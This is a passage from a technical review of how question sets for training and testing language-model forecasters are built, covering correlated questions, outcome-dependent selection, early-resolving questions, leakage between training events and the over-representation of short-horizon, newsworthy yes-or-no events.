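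With 1,000 questions and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, so the set is worth about 20 independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which is also 20. The damage is much smaller if the correlation stays within small groups:

| 1,000 questions | Divisor | Equivalent number of independent questions |
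|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 events with 10 questions each, correlation 0.05 within an event | 1.45 | 690 |
| 125 data series with 8 resolution dates each, correlation 0.5 within a series | 4.5 | 222 |
| Correlation 0.05 between all questions | 50.95 | 20 |

A trainer can therefore gain more by spreading forecast dates over several years than by adding another thousand shares on the same date. The relevant correlation is between the errors that remain after a good forecast. Two temperature questions that both resolve NO because winter is coming aren't correlated in this sense, since a good forecast would expect both outcomes.

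The formula applies to averages, such as a test score or the frequency of a type of event. Correlated questions can still teach a model about differences, for example which companies suffer most in a slump.

### 100,000 extra questions for a market dataset

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and model-written ones. They started with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and picked a random forecast date for each, between the market's opening and its scheduled close. The prompt included news headlines from before that date. For a larger run, they added 100,000 questions from Lightning Rod's automatic generator (90,000 according to the paper's conclusion).

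The test set consisted of 1,265 Polymarket questions with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. Turtel and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find and remove questions whose headlines revealed later information. The main results come from ReMax, a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with a learned baseline:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
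| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| Trained with 100,000 generated questions added, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The generated questions seem to improve the Brier score by 0.009, but the first trained model made one forecast per question, while the second combined seven. In *Future-as-Label*, taking the median of seven forecasts improved an untrained model's Brier score on Metaculus questions by 0.008. The trained models' 95% intervals also overlap, at 0.187 to 0.211 for the smaller training set and 0.178 to 0.203 for the larger one.

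A slightly more favourable result came from GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which scored 0.192 after training on the larger set, apparently with single forecasts. No method trained on only the Polymarket questions did better than 0.199, so the larger set came with an improvement of at least 0.007. But even this model's lead of 0.010 over o1 was not statistically significant.

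The generated questions did not clearly improve calibration. Most of the improvement came from the first 10,000 questions, and the further drop in calibration error from 0.067 to 0.062 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Training on the larger set also needed more safeguards. Large, noisy datasets could lead the model to produce nonsense or mix Chinese and English, so Turtel and colleagues penalized both.

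They then simulated betting on the test questions. For each question, they bought one YES share if the model's probability was above the market price and one NO share if it was below, adding one cent for costs. The ReMax model with the generated questions made $52 on stakes of $433, a return of 12%. The modified GRPO model made $54 on $428, and o1 made $39.

If market prices were correct and the bets independent, the total profit would have a standard deviation of about √(1,265 × 0.151), or $14. A profit of $52 is therefore unlikely to be luck. The $13 lead over o1 could easily be luck, since chance alone would produce a typical difference of $14 if the two models took opposite sides on a quarter of the questions. Almost all of the ReMax model's profit came from markets with prices between 40 and 60 cents, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. One cent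 may be too low an estimate of the cost of trading in thin markets, and the test set excluded only markets with no trading.

### Opposites, combinations and conditions

Logical variants of a question can test a forecaster before anyone knows the outcome. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had a language model turn ordinary questions into related sets and checked whether the forecasts fitted together. They used ten checks, including these:

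| Check | Questions | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will A happen? Will A not happen? | The probabilities add up to 100%. |
| Conjunction | Will A happen? Will B happen? Will both happen? | The probability of both is no higher than that of either one. |
| Conditional | Will A happen? If A happens, will B? Will both happen? | The first two probabilities multiply to give the third. |

The main measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. In the negation check, the probabilities given to an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, the threshold for failing. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points off, but they score 0.057 because the measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs.

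A coherent forecaster can still be wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire by a certain date. One model gives 90% to a signing and 10% to no signing. Its forecasts add up to 100%, but its expected Brier score is 0.73. Another model gives 15% to a signing and 80% to no signing. Its forecasts add up to only 95%, but their average expected score is better, at 0.096. A negation check tests only whether the two forecasts add up to 100%, so a model trained on this check alone could pass by answering 50% to every question.

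Some checks nevertheless give useful hints about accuracy. Across the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, errors on the conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on platform questions and 0.71 on questions generated from news. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so the better forecasters were, if anything, less coherent on the news questions. Stronger models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, which explains part of the link. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more coherent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

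The checks are most useful when outcomes are years away. The paper includes 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028, and Chandak and colleagues later used them to test OpenForecaster-8B.

Variants add less to training on outcomes than their number suggests. Negating a question adds no new event. ForecastBench's 6,435 questions from 2024 can form about 6.2 million pairs, but the outcomes of these pairs all follow from the same 6,435 answers. Pairs can still teach a model how events depend on each other, for example that a record high for the S&P 500 is less likely in a recession. The models that Karger and colleagues tested in 2024 were weak at judging such dependence. On a set that included pairs, the best model had a Brier score of 0.130, while expert forecasters would have scored 0.076 even if their separate forecasts were combined as though the events were independent.

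Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, combined logical variants of questions with real outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the variants, GPT-5.1 forecast each one, and a smaller Qwen model learned to revise the forecasts after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning for the whole group of related questions. The training gave about equal weight to accuracy on the original questions, coherence within the group and closeness to GPT-5.1's forecasts.

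The Brier score on later ForecastBench questions improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and negation errors fell by 89%. Coherence alone accounts for little of this gain. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent values removed all contradictions but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without the special training also removed all contradictions, but made the score 4% worse. When Yuan and colleagues left out GPT-5.1's reasoning, their method improved the score by only 2.7%. The variants seem to help mainly because each prompts GPT-5.1 to gather different evidence. Some of the benefit may also come from making more forecasts, since averaging ten forecasts of the original question improved the score by 6.6%.

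### Hospital notes, company filings and trade data

Any series of dated documents can supply questions if later documents reveal what happened. In 2026, Turtel and colleagues at Lightning Rod extended *Future-as-Label* from news to three other sources. Each study trained an open-weight model and compared it with GPT-5 and with a constant forecast, the share of YES answers in the training set:

| | Clinical notes | Company filings | Trade data and news |
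|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 6,400 | 5,609 | 4,972 |
| Test questions | 500 | 500 | 452 |
| YES answers in training | 24.8% | 32.9% | 14.9% |
| Brier score, constant forecast | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.095 |
| Brier score, untrained model | 0.199 | 0.238 | 0.143 |
| Brier score, trained model | 0.145 | 0.198 | 0.079 |
| Brier score, GPT-5 | 0.146 | 0.199 | 0.120 |

*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) uses notes from 702 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care patients. It splits each record at a random time before discharge. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated questions from the earlier notes, such as whether the patient would need a ventilator, receive a blood transfusion or die during the stay, and then answered them using the later notes.

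MIMIC-III partly avoids the usual problem with knowledge cutoffs, which is that a model may already know the answers to questions about past events. Its records cover 2001 to 2012, but access is restricted, so a model is less likely to know what happened to a patient than who won an election. The records could still be in the training data, which OpenAI does not disclose for GPT-5 or for GPT-OSS-120B, the model used in the study.

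Training improved both calibration and the ranking of patients by risk. The calibration error fell from 0.127 to 0.040. In 80% of pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, the trained model gave the higher probability to the event that happened, up from 70% before training. The lead of 0.0004 over GPT-5 is too small to be meaningful, especially since each admission supplied about ten questions with related answers. For example, a patient who gets worse may need a ventilator and a transfusion and then die. If the correlation within an admission is 0.1, the 500 test questions provide about as much information as 266 independent ones. All the patients also came from one hospital, and Gemini's answers may contain mistakes.

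*Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from the risks that American companies must describe in their regular filings. One question is whether the betting company DraftKings will disclose by 30 June 2025 that a change in state law has forced it to stop operating somewhere. Gemini again wrote the questions and resolved them using each company's later filings.

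The trained model, Qwen3-32B, was much better calibrated than GPT-5, with an error of 0.029 against 0.081, although their Brier scores were almost equal. Qwen3-32B did best on legal and regulatory events, with a Brier score of 0.109. On revenue and sales it scored 0.253, slightly worse than before training and worse than always answering 50%.

The labels record only what companies disclose. If a company loses customers but doesn't report it in a way that matches the question, the label is NO. The model then learns to give probabilities that are too low, as it would from a resolver that misses events. This matters most to an investor who worries about hidden problems.

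Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, combined a template with news. They used a monthly index of supply disruptions for 25 countries and 88 types of product. One question was whether the index for furniture, which stood at 0.53 in October 2025, would rise by more than 0.35 in the next month. The threshold is one standard deviation of past monthly changes, and it largely determines the share of YES answers. If the changes were normally distributed, about 16% would exceed it, which is close to the 14.9% of YES answers in the training set.

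GPT-5 did worse than the constant forecast on these questions, while the trained model did better. Disruptions occurred in 16 of the 46 cases that the trained model rated most likely and in four of GPT-5's top 46, about as many as random selection would give.

The model may not have learned to use the news. The prompt also gives the current value of the index and its latest change, which the constant forecast ignores. A simple statistical formula based on those two numbers might do as well as the trained model, but the study didn't test one. An automatic analysis of the model's reasoning gives another reason for doubt. After training, the share of answers that used an explicit forecasting model, such as a continuing trend, rose from 25% to 96%, while the share that connected evidence such as news events to the outcome barely changed, from 67% to 70%.

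The test covers only four months, and a port strike or a new tariff can affect many products at once. If outcomes in the same month have a correlation of 0.05, the 452 questions provide about as much information as 68 independent ones. Researchers can widen their confidence intervals to account for this correlation, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the standard correction is unreliable for small test sets. Adding products from the same four months would help little, but covering more months would make the result more convincing.

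## How does the selection of questions give away their answers?

A question set can mislead a model even when every recorded answer is correct. This happens when an event's outcome affects whether a question about it enters the set, which is called outcome-dependent selection. The model then learns how often the events in the set happened, which can be far from how often such events happen in the world.

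### How 5% becomes 72%

Suppose a warehouse fire that closes a motorway has a 5% chance of happening in a given district in a given month. If it happens, newspapers cover it, and a pipeline turns the coverage into a question half the time. If it doesn't, there is little to write about, and the chance of a question is only 1%. Out of 10,000 cases, the 500 with a fire produce 250 questions and the 9,500 without one produce 95, so 72% of the 345 questions resolve YES.

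The training data leaves out the 9,655 cases without a question, so under a proper scoring rule the model gets the best expected reward by answering 72%, however much data it has. But when someone later asks about a district without knowing what will happen there, the true chance is still 5%. Answering 72% then has an expected Brier score of 0.50 (lower is better), compared with 0.0475 for answering 5% and 0.25 for answering 50%.

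In general, let p be the true chance of the event, a the chance of a question if it happens and b the chance of a question if it does not. The share of questions that resolve YES is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Put differently, selection multiplies the odds of a YES by a/b. In the example, a/b is 50, so odds of 1 to 19 become 50 to 19. Much smaller ratios also distort forecasts:

| True chance | Learned if a/b = 2 | Learned if a/b = 10 | Learned if a/b = 50 |
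|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 72% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 93% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 98% |

As with resolver errors, a test set from the same source won't reveal the problem, because it has the same bias. Dividing the model's odds by a/b would correct the bias, but a/b is hard to estimate because there is no record of the questions that were never written. The ratio also probably varies by topic, for example between warehouse fires and court rulings.

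Selecting questions by facts known on the forecast date does not give away their answers. A trainer who keeps only questions about elections gets a narrow set, but its share of YES answers still reflects how elections turn out.

### News about things that happened

According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, questions written from news lean towards YES because newspapers report events more often than non-events. For example, a newspaper may report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but it rarely reports that schools in Washington are staying open.

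The wording of the questions often makes this bias worse. One question in Daily Oracle, which Dai and colleagues generated from daily news, asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Another asks whether a recall of apple juice will grow to 133,500 cases. Both resolved YES. Before the events, nobody had a reason to ask about that block or that number, and a sensible forecaster would have put both probabilities close to zero. Dai and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are overly specific in this way, although they call this judgment subjective.

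A model trained on questions written after the event can learn that an odd detail is a sign the event happened. This is the opposite of good forecasting, in which each added detail should lower the probability, since a body is more likely to be found in a trash can somewhere in Detroit than in one on Omira Street.

**Paired questions** are a partial remedy. Daily Oracle's program prompts for one question with the answer yes and one with the answer no, and Paleka and colleagues altered questions slightly so that the new versions resolved the other way. This stops a model from scoring well by always answering yes, but it does not restore the true probabilities. Suppose a program pairs the Omira Street question with an invented one about the next street. A model that can't tell which is real learns to answer 50% to both, when the true chance of each was tiny. If the invented question looks different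 in some way, the model can learn to spot invented questions instead.

**Open-ended questions** avoid the lean towards YES because their answers aren't YES or NO. But the question about Ukraine's prime minister still presupposes a change, so the model can't learn from it how often such changes happen. The choice of articles can also favour surprising answers. Suppose the favourite for a post has an 80% chance of getting it, and an outsider's appointment is twice as likely as the favourite's to lead to a question. The favourite is then the correct answer to only 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or 67%, of the questions.

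News can also leave out failures. If a company shuts down early in 2025, newspapers soon stop writing about it. Someone in 2024 could reasonably have asked about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the answer would have been zero, but a pipeline that generates questions from late-2025 news is unlikely to produce that question. The companies in the question set are mostly survivors, so the model may learn to underestimate how often companies fail. Finance researchers call this survivorship bias.

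### Does writing the question first solve the problem?

In question-first generation, the writer doesn't know the outcome, so a/b is 1 at this stage. Bosse and colleagues found that 29% of answers were YES, which is close to the share on Metaculus. This is reassuring, but it is only a rough check because the two sets cover different events.

Wang and colleagues also tried to ignore outcomes, but their question set looks more suspicious. In the first release, 62% of the questions resolved YES, as did 63% of an earlier set of 232 written questions. Among 300 Polymarket questions from the same month as the earlier set, 22% resolved YES. One possible cause is that the agents could see the outcomes of some questions when they wrote them.

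Access to news from after the forecast date does not seem to have raised the share of questions that resolved YES. The agents that wrote about geopolitics, sport, culture and weather could search the open web, including such news, while those that wrote about politics, technology, finance and the economy could use only earlier sources. In both groups, about 62% of the questions resolved YES. This comparison is weak evidence, however, because the share of YES can naturally differ between subjects. The thresholds may explain the share better. For company results, for example, the system uses the midpoint of the company's own guidance, which companies have a reason to set low.

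Outcomes can also affect which questions stay in the set after they are written. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues discard doubtful answers. This may remove more NOs than YESes, because it is hard to prove that an obscure event did not happen. If the resolver is confident about 95% of events that happened and 70% of those that didn't, a/b is 1.36, and a true chance of 20% becomes 25% among the questions that remain. This distortion is much smaller than the one in the warehouse example.

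### Questions that resolved early

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* uses a time traveller to illustrate another problem. If a visitor from 2035 asks whether we will find alien life before 2040, and already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could be certain of a no.

Some questions downloaded from forecasting platforms give away their answers because they could have resolved only one way by the time they were collected. Halawi and colleagues tested their system on questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, without checking whether each deadline had passed. One question was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. It could enter the set by resolving YES, but it could not resolve NO until 2036. *Pitfalls* found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary.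 The share was at least 10% in PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark by Tao and colleagues with questions that had resolved by August 2024.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 questions about events that each have a 30% chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly over the period. After one year, about 30 events have happened and the other 970 questions are still open. A trainer who downloads the resolved questions gets 30, all answered YES. In the formula, b is zero, so the learned probability is 100% whatever the true chance was.

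If a question asks whether something will last until a certain date, any answer that arrives before that date is NO. For example, a question written in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. By 2025 the answer was known to be no, but it could not have been YES until 2026. Training on these early answers, or on the early YES answers to questions about whether something will happen, teaches the model that change comes sooner than it really does.

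The affected questions (3.8% and 10%) are not spread evenly across deadlines. Every resolved question whose deadline is still in the future must have resolved early, so the model's only examples of deadlines several years away, if it has any, are questions that resolved early.

The remedy is to keep only questions whose deadline has passed, whatever their answer. Bosse and colleagues did this by waiting until the last deadline had passed before resolving any question. The drawback is that the set can't include questions with distant deadlines.

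The selection rule has to use a market's original deadline rather than the date it closed. For Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues use the closing date, which can still give away answers if a market closes as soon as its event happens. A market with a December deadline that resolved YES in February would qualify for a period ending on 1 March, but if the event had not happened, the market would still be open and would be left out.

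Recent question sets still have the problem. Some questions in the first release from Wang and colleagues have deadlines around the end of 2026, yet all had answers by 17 September. The paper's example of a Polymarket question is whether OpenAI will release GPT-6 by 30 September. Polymarket questions were eligible only if they resolved by 16 September, and this one could resolve that early only if the answer was YES, because a release remained possible until the end of the month. The 300 older Polymarket questions include deadlines up to 671 days after the forecast date, around the end of 2027, although the paper appeared in October 2026.

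### Filters that look at the answer

A trainer can also introduce the bias while cleaning a set that had none. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from Forecast-Dojo's, describes a test built from Polymarket questions and archived Reddit posts. The researchers started with 3,427 resolved markets, 83% of which had ended in NO. A language model judged how strongly earlier Reddit posts supported the winning side of each market, and the researchers kept only markets with strong evidence. They then balanced the answers, which left 106 YES and 110 NO.

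The final set contains 18% of the original YES markets but only 4% of the NO markets, so a YES market was about 4.8 times as likely to be kept. A model trained on a set built this way would learn to assign a probability of about 20% to an event with a 5% chance. Since the counts are known, the trainer could correct for this average shift.

The evidence filter does damage that is harder to undo. Wang and colleagues object that it favours questions whose answers are already in the archive. It removes markets where Reddit users were confidently wrong, so a model trained on the rest would learn to rely on Reddit too much. It also makes research look more useful than it is. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested, in one case from 0.234 to 0.179, but the filter had removed many of the markets where the posts would have misled them.

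Forecast-Dojo has a less visible filter of this kind. To remove obvious questions, Ye and colleagues drop an event if the market probability of the outcome that happened averaged more than about 95% over the market's life. Suppose 100 markets trade at 97% for NO until shortly before the end, and that price is accurate. The filter drops the 97 that resolve NO and keeps the three that resolve YES, because YES had traded at only 3% for most of the time. A model trained on what remains would learn that these long shots always happen.

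This step and a check for price movements together removed only 188 of 1,965 training events, so few events are affected. The filter for trading activity can have the opposite effect. For events with several options, it counts trades in the option that won, so an event may fail if a little-traded outsider wins but passes if the heavily traded favourite does. This makes surprises rarer in the set than in the world.

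Both filters are easy to fix. To remove obvious questions, a trainer can use the market price on the forecast date, as Afifi and colleagues did. This treats questions the same whether they eventually resolve YES or NO. A filter for trading activity could similarly count trades in all options before the forecast date.

Background news requires the same care. Wang and colleagues describe a benchmark called Agentic Time Machine, whose filter for leaked information has access to the correct answer. The filter once withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. If a filter removes correct predictions and leaves wrong ones, a model learns to discount predictions. Wang and colleagues' own filter therefore evaluates each page by its date and content, without access to the question or the answer.

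### Guessing from the wording alone

Researchers can find such clues by hiding the evidence and checking whether a simple program can still guess the answers. Language researchers have used this method for years. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) recounts that in tests of whether one sentence follows from another, programs often found the right label without seeing the first sentence.

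*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* applied the method to forecasting with DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, too early to know about the events in question. The researchers trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. For yes-or-no questions, they balanced the answers so that a constant guess would be right half the time. For Daily Oracle they used questions with four options, where chance is 25%. (The paper's main text describes these as yes-or-no questions, but the appendix with the details of the experiment says four options.)

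| Questions | Accuracy | Chance | Share of the gap between chance and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, four options | up to 80% | 25% | 73% |
| Daily Oracle method with a newer model and better prompts, four options | 55% | 25% | 40% |
| Manifold, yes or no | 59% | 50% | 18% |
| Metaculus, yes or no | 55% | 50% | 10% |

The 55% on the remade questions is more than twice chance, while the 55% on Metaculus is barely above it. Better prompts and a newer question writer reduced the clues in Daily Oracle but left many. A likely source of these clues is the wrong options, which a language model writes after reading the right one.

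A program can guess some answers correctly even when the questions have no flaw. If bills introduced in parliament usually fail, the program can learn this from earlier questions, and a forecaster should learn it too. This may explain some or all of the results for Metaculus and Manifold.

A newer experiment found few clues in market questions. In *ALPHABET*, Ye and colleagues had GLM-4.5-Air forecast Forecast-Dojo's later events from the question alone. Its Brier score, on the 0-to-2 scale, was 0.801 before training and 0.765 after, compared with 0.771 for a uniform guess. Training on 1,028 market events therefore did not teach it a shortcut that worked on the wording of later ones. When the trained model could also read the articles it had found, it scored 0.628. GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model, scored 0.725 without evidence, but that may be because it knows more about the people and organisations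 involved.

A good result on this test doesn't rule out outcome-dependent selection, because the test finds clues that differ between questions but misses a shift that affects them all. If all the questions about warehouse fires have the same wording, nothing in the text separates YES from NO, so a classifier gets 50% of them right after balancing. A model trained on the original set still learns to answer 72% instead of 5%.

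Removing individual questions that the classifier gets right would create the same bias as dropping questions that a forecaster finds too easy. A safer approach is to compare the classifier's accuracy on whole sets and fix the question writer when that accuracy is too high. *Pitfalls* made this comparison when it remade Daily Oracle, and the drop in accuracy from 80% to 55% shows that such changes can help.

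### When one training event reveals another

Even without any of these biases, one question can give away the answer to another, because training on a question can store its outcome in the model's weights. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a model that first learns who won an election and is then asked who will win the primaries. The winner of the election must have won a primary, so the model can answer from memory, and the reward then reinforces recall instead of the judgment the question was meant to train.

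Sorting the questions by date helps keep the model from learning results in the wrong order, such as an election before its primaries, but it works only partly when questions take months to resolve. For example, if the trainer sorts by resolution date, the model reaches a question asked in January about a June event after training on events from February to May. It then forecasts June with knowledge from May, whatever forecast date the prompt gives. *Pitfalls* notes that this teaches the model to predict only over short horizons.

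Sorting by forecast date has the opposite problem. The model trains on the June outcome of a question asked in January before it reaches a question asked in February about April.

To avoid both problems, the trainer would have to wait until all the questions in one round had resolved before choosing the forecast date for the next. Mantic's training questions cover 17 months, which would allow only five complete rounds with three-month horizons. Questions within a round could still reveal each other's answers unless the trainer used all of them in a single update. *Pitfalls* suggests penalising memorisation instead, but doesn't propose a method.

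It is unclear how much this leakage matters in practice. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training on OpenForesight in order of resolution date and training in random order. One possible reason is that most of its 52,000 questions concern unrelated events, so few give away the answers to others. But the validation set was too small to reveal a slight effect, and sorting by resolution date still leaves some leakage. The model that Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained did begin to memorise outcomes when it saw questions more than once.

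The same leak can reach the test set. In *Future-as-Label*, the first test questions have a forecast date of 1 February 2025, two days after the last training questions. Some of those training questions took weeks to resolve. A model trained on whether a merger won approval by late February could use that knowledge to answer a 1 February test question about the same merger. This overlap affects at most the last few weeks of a seven-month training period, so it probably explains little of the model's improvement. Forecast-Dojo avoids the overlap by leaving out every event that was open on both sides of the boundary between training and test data.

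## Which kinds of events are over-represented, and why?

A question set that gives no clues to its answers can still cover an unrepresentative mix of events. Compared with the matters people have to judge, most sets contain too many events that settle within weeks, fit a yes-or-no question, make the news and are easy to check. Some of this bias comes from the sources, but trainers add to it with rules that are each reasonable on their own. For example, Bosse and colleagues treat timely resolution as a primary quality of their questions, and varied horizons and usefulness for decisions as secondary.

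### Short horizons

A training question should open after the model's knowledge cutoff, and it has to resolve before training starts. Ye and colleagues list January 2026 as the cutoff of Claude Opus 4.8, so a developer who trained this model further in December 2026 would have a window of about 11 months. A one-month question fits if it opens in the first ten of these months, and a six-month question fits only if it opens in the first five. If questions open evenly over the window, the share that can resolve in time is (11 − h)/11 for a horizon of h months. The same calculation for a longer window gives higher shares:

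| Horizon | Can resolve within 11 months | Can resolve within 19 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 95% |
| 3 months | 73% | 84% |
| 6 months | 45% | 68% |
| 10 months | 9% | 47% |
| 12 months | 0% | 37% |
| 24 months | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a trainer opens equal numbers of one-month, six-month and ten-month questions, spread evenly over 11 months. Of the questions that resolve by the end, 63% have a one-month horizon and only 6% have a ten-month horizon. The ten-month questions that resolve all open in the first month and close in the last, so their outcomes depend on events in the same period. They probably provide less independent information than the same number of questions spread across different periods.

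The horizons in published sets are mostly shorter than the window requires:

| Question set | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Daily questions from Chen and colleagues | 24 hours |
| *Future-as-Label* | Days to several weeks |
| OpenForesight | At least one day, but the background news is at least a month old |
| FutureSearch | Up to ten weeks after the research |
| Forecast-Dojo | Two days to just under nine months |
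| ForecastBench's template questions | Seven days to ten years |

Most Forecast-Dojo events are far shorter than nine months. The number of forecast dates per event grows with the square root of the event's length, starting from a minimum of three. The 1,338 training events have 5,325 forecast dates, or about four each. If the later checks for leaked information removed few dates, an average this low means that at least three quarters of the events have six dates or fewer, and so last about six weeks at most. The dataset also has no events shorter than eight days, a cutoff that excluded a third of the original pool.

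In OpenForesight, the question writer sets the opening date a few days before the article, or a few weeks for slower events. But the retrieval program excludes the last month of news, so in practice the model forecasts at least a month ahead, even for a football match. A few questions seem to have much longer horizons. Chandak and colleagues include one about which African country will host the G20 summit in November 2025, although their training articles end in April. The question's background mentions that South Africa holds the G20 presidency, so the answer was almost certain. When an article can settle a question about a distant event, it is usually because someone has already announced the plan.

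ForecastBench includes long horizons because it is meant to test models over many years. Its questions from 2024 with the three longest horizons resolve in 2027, 2029 and 2034, so they can't yet supply outcomes for training.

The simplest correction is to train a model with an older cutoff. Claude Opus 4.6 has a reported cutoff of May 2025, which gives the 19-month window in the table and makes some one-year questions possible. But older models are usually weaker, and developers mostly want to improve their newest one. The window also shrinks if the trainer counts from the model's release rather than its cutoff, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends.

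Private records that the model has probably not seen, such as the hospital notes that Turtel and colleagues used, can supply questions about events from before its training cutoff. A company's old project files could support questions with horizons of several years. This works only for outcomes that the model can't infer from public history. For example, a model that knows about the 2008 financial crisis has an unfair advantage in forecasting a builder's later sales from its 2007 records.

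A trainer could also use the crowd's current forecast as a provisional answer, as Karger and colleagues do when they score forecasts on open market questions. This would allow training today on a question about 2030, but few traders are interested in a market that pays out in four years.

### Yes-or-no questions

Prediction markets favour yes-or-no questions because each share pays out on a single event. Even a Polymarket event with ten candidates consists of ten yes-or-no markets. Of the 48,754 questions that Halawi and colleagues collected from five platforms, 69% were yes-or-no.

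FutureSearch's instructions allow only yes-or-no questions, though automatic pipelines could use other formats. Yes-or-no questions are easy to score, and the resolver needs to establish just one fact. Scoring an open-ended question requires another model to decide whether, for example, "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" are the same answer. Chandak and colleagues used two grading models, which agreed on about 97% of responses, and the researchers agreed with the models' grades in over 95% of cases. Grading can therefore introduce errors in a few per cent of cases, in addition to the errors already in the recorded answers.

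Filters can also change the mix of question formats. In Forecast-Dojo, yes-or-no questions make up 45% of the training events but only 17% of the later test events. Ye and colleagues required more trading for yes-or-no questions (200 shares a day on 80% of days) than for events with several options (50 shares a day on 70% of days). Trading in the typical market fell over time, so the stricter rule probably removed more of the yes-or-no questions.

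Open-ended questions add events that nobody thought to list. Chandak and colleagues give the example of asking in which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% by September 2025. A yes-or-no version would have to name a company, and thinking of the right company is a large part of the task.

But their question set is narrow in other ways. About 65% of the answers are people or places, and colours are slightly more common than organisations. Each answer must be short, unique and not a number, which excludes explanations and lists of several winners. A question can ask who will become finance minister but not how large the deficit will be.

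Adding question formats is easier than lengthening forecast horizons. A trainer can use markets for yes-or-no questions, news articles for questions answered with a name, and statistics for questions answered with a numerical range, and choose how many of each to include.

### Newsworthy topics

The topics of a question set depend heavily on where the questions come from. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reprints a breakdown of ForecastBench's 2024 questions. The platform columns show only the questions that ForecastBench took from each platform, mostly those with active trading:

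| Topic | All of ForecastBench | Polymarket | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and defence | 52% | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| Economics and business | 14% | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| Sports | 11% | 51% | 2% | 17% |
| Politics and government | 5% | 21% | 18% | 4% |
| Health and biology | 5% | 0.3% | 10% | 2% |
| Science and technology | 4% | 2% | 24% | 18% |
| Everything else | 9% | 8% | 23% | 52% |

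ForecastBench has so many security questions because 3,220 of its 6,402 questions come from ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests. Without them, security would make up 4% of the set. Security's share depends on how many countries and event types fit a template, not on how important security is. On the platforms, the mix of topics depends more on users' interests. *Pitfalls* adds that markets in general have too many questions about American politics, business and sport.

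FutureSearch's set of 1,499 questions has yet another mix of topics. Bosse and colleagues used a program to group the questions by similarity and a language model to name the groups. Regulation accounts for 22.5% of the questions, US government and public policy for 12.6%, markets and the economy for 11.7%, international security for 11.2% and court cases for 10%. The names are approximate, since the US government group includes a question about homicides in Guatemala. No group is mainly about science or medicine, although the regulation group includes some questions about drug approvals.

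The timing of the seed texts explains part of this mix. Of the 2,500 seeds, 1,800 covered events of the previous two weeks and came from GDELT, a project that collects news from around the world. Another 200 were articles from the previous five days. Gaza diplomacy and Iran's nuclear programme, both prominent in the news at the time, account for 12% of the questions. Collecting seeds over a whole year would reduce the share of questions about any single crisis.

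OpenForesight draws on an even smaller selection of news. Forbes supplied 44% of its source articles, and all of them are in English. When Ye and colleagues repeated the method, they used the Hindustan Times, the Irish Times, the Economic Times, Mint and Fox News, again in English. In both cases the checker favours the question that matters to the most people, so a question about a local planning dispute tends not to be selected even if the newspaper covers it.

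English coverage also matters for market questions. For Forecast-Dojo, a language model read the 15 most relevant articles from an English-language archive and judged whether they contained enough evidence for an informed forecast. A Brazilian court case could fail this test even if the Portuguese-language press had covered it for months.

Forecast-Dojo even oversamples newsworthy days. It divides each event's life into periods and picks one forecast date from each, weighting how far the market price moved that day at 70% and the total volume of news at 30%. Days when nothing changes are therefore rarer in the training set than in real life, where a forecaster often has to decide that the latest news doesn't matter.

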